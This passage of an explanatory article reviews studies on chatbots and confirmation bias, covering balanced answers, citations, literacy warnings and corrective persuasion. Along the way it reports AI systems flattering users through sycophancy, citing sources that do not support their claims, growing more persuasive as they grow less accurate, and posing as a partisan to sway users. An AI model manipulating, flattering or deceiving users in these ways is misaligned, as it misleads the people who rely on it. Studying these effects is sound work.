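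Neither study measured whether anyone's beliefs changed. Everyone used the same chatbot, so the results can't show that balance caused the trust. The believers may also have liked Infobot because it treated their theory as equal to climate science. Dubey told Dolan that this kind of balance risks creating a false equivalence and legitimising misinformation.

It is unclear whether conspiracy believers would trust a chatbot that described their doubts and then answered them, because the chatbot would no longer give both sides equal standing.

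### Citations

Links to sources might persuade people to take an unwelcome answer seriously. *The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* tested this idea on divisive subjects such as gun laws and abortion. Each participant read six screenshots of answers that GPT-4o had written from a liberal, moderate or conservative point of view. Half of the answers had three citations, and the rest had none. The analysis covered 66 Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative.

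*The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025) found no significant effect of citations on trust, whether or not the answer agreed with the reader. But on seven-point scales, readers rated the chatbot's competence about 0.55 points higher and its morality about 0.97 points higher when it confirmed their beliefs than when it challenged them. They trusted moderate answers nearly as much as answers that agreed with them, so a company may not have to confirm users' political views to keep their trust. However, the sample was small, and participants saw only screenshots, so they could not click on the sources.

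*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) did find that citations raised trust when people asked a live chatbot questions, even when the citations were random. Trust fell when people checked the citations. Both studies can be right if readers treat citations as a sign of quality on most subjects but judge political answers by their conclusions.

More trust would not always be an improvement, because the citations chatbots give often fail to support the claims beside them. A reader who trusts an answer because it has links may end up with less accurate beliefs. Readers can use citations to weigh evidence fairly if they open the sources and compare them. Neither study tested whether readers did this more carefully when an answer challenged their views, or whether their beliefs changed.

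### Warnings

A company could warn users about a chatbot's answers instead of changing them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short notice before a political conversation. It explained that models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they may emphasise one side, and that people can instruct them to persuade or manipulate.

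In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The chatbot tried to change their view, and always argued against it unless they had started near the middle. Across both experiments, the warning reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48%, or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. It did not significantly reduce their trust in AI generally. Also telling some people in the second experiment which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference.

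The warning is good protection against manipulation for a few sentences of text, but a more doubtful remedy for confirmation bias. The chatbots mostly argued against what participants believed, so those who were warned stayed closer to their original opinions. They may have spotted weak arguments, or used the warning as a reason to ignore good ones. Orchinik and Rand say future work should look for ways to make people more discerning instead of more sceptical of everything.

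A warning might work quite differently if the chatbot agrees with the user, which is the more common danger in ordinary use, because the warning would have to make people doubt something they were pleased to read. The experiments didn't include this case. The simulations by Chandra and colleagues suggest that warnings about sycophancy help but leave some users misled.

Warnings may also weaken accurate corrections less than misleading ones. In *Just the Facts*, belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 9.1 points when people knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds and by 10.9 points when they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But those people were told only about the chatbot's aim, while Orchinik and Rand also warned that its information might be selective. No experiment has yet given the same warning before both an honest correction and a misleading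 one, so it is not known whether such a warning helps people tell them apart.

### Whether a chatbot should try to change minds

A chatbot designed to change beliefs has a slant, even if its makers call it a correction. An expert quoted by New Zealand's Science Media Centre called the conspiracy research a double-edged sword, because someone might use the same method to convince people that conspiracy theories are true. The trials by Hackenburg and colleagues give this worry some support, since models became more persuasive even as their claims became less accurate. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), partisan chatbots shifted people's views towards the chatbot's bias even when those people supported the other party.

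The objection also applies to well-meaning designers, because somebody has to choose the position the chatbot argues for. Walter's chatbot argued for keeping aid to Ukraine at its current level. If the government had doubled its aid the week before, the same instructions would have made the chatbot argue for twice as much. A participant who had thought hard about the war and wanted to end all aid, or to increase it, had no obvious reason to accept the government's figure in either case.

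Defenders of corrective chatbots can reply that a chatbot influences people whatever it does. One that agrees with a false belief can strengthen it, and one that changes the subject leaves it in place. That is true, but the same argument would excuse almost any kind of persuasion, so it can't justify a corrective chatbot without some limit on the chatbot's methods.

*Just the Facts* offers a more convincing reply, because the methods people would object to most turned out to be unnecessary. The chatbot did about as well when it tried only to inform, when people knew its purpose and when it wrote half as much. It did much worse when it had to rely on feelings and stories. A company could therefore correct a false belief openly, with evidence users can check, and without flattering users or wearing them down.

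This reply is strong for settled questions. A chatbot that explains why the moon landings were real is no more biased than an encyclopedia that does the same, provided it corrects falsehoods that suit the left as readily as those that suit the right. The chatbot would still need outside checks.

The reply is much weaker for contested questions. An instruction to inform people about immigration doesn't settle which facts to include, and a chatbot has no good claim to decide that the user should end up with a centrist view. The design tested by Kim and colleagues also raises the problem of deception. A chatbot has no party, so outside an experiment, a product that posed as a Republican to make Democrats feel warmer towards Republicans would be deceiving its users, even if it was meant to benefit them.

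Letting people turn on a setting that makes the chatbot argue against them would meet part of the objection. But the people with the strongest confirmation bias may be the least likely to use it. Participants in several of these trials enjoyed the challenging chatbots less, and they were being paid to take part. *When AI is (not) in your camp*, which covers five studies with 3,293 Americans and Germans, found that both conservatives and liberals trust a chatbot more when it shares their politics. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when correcting people's misconceptions about economics if they thought it was politically biased. A company that wants its chatbot's corrections to persuade both sides therefore has a practical reason, as well as an ethical one, to limit them to questions that the evidence can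 settle.
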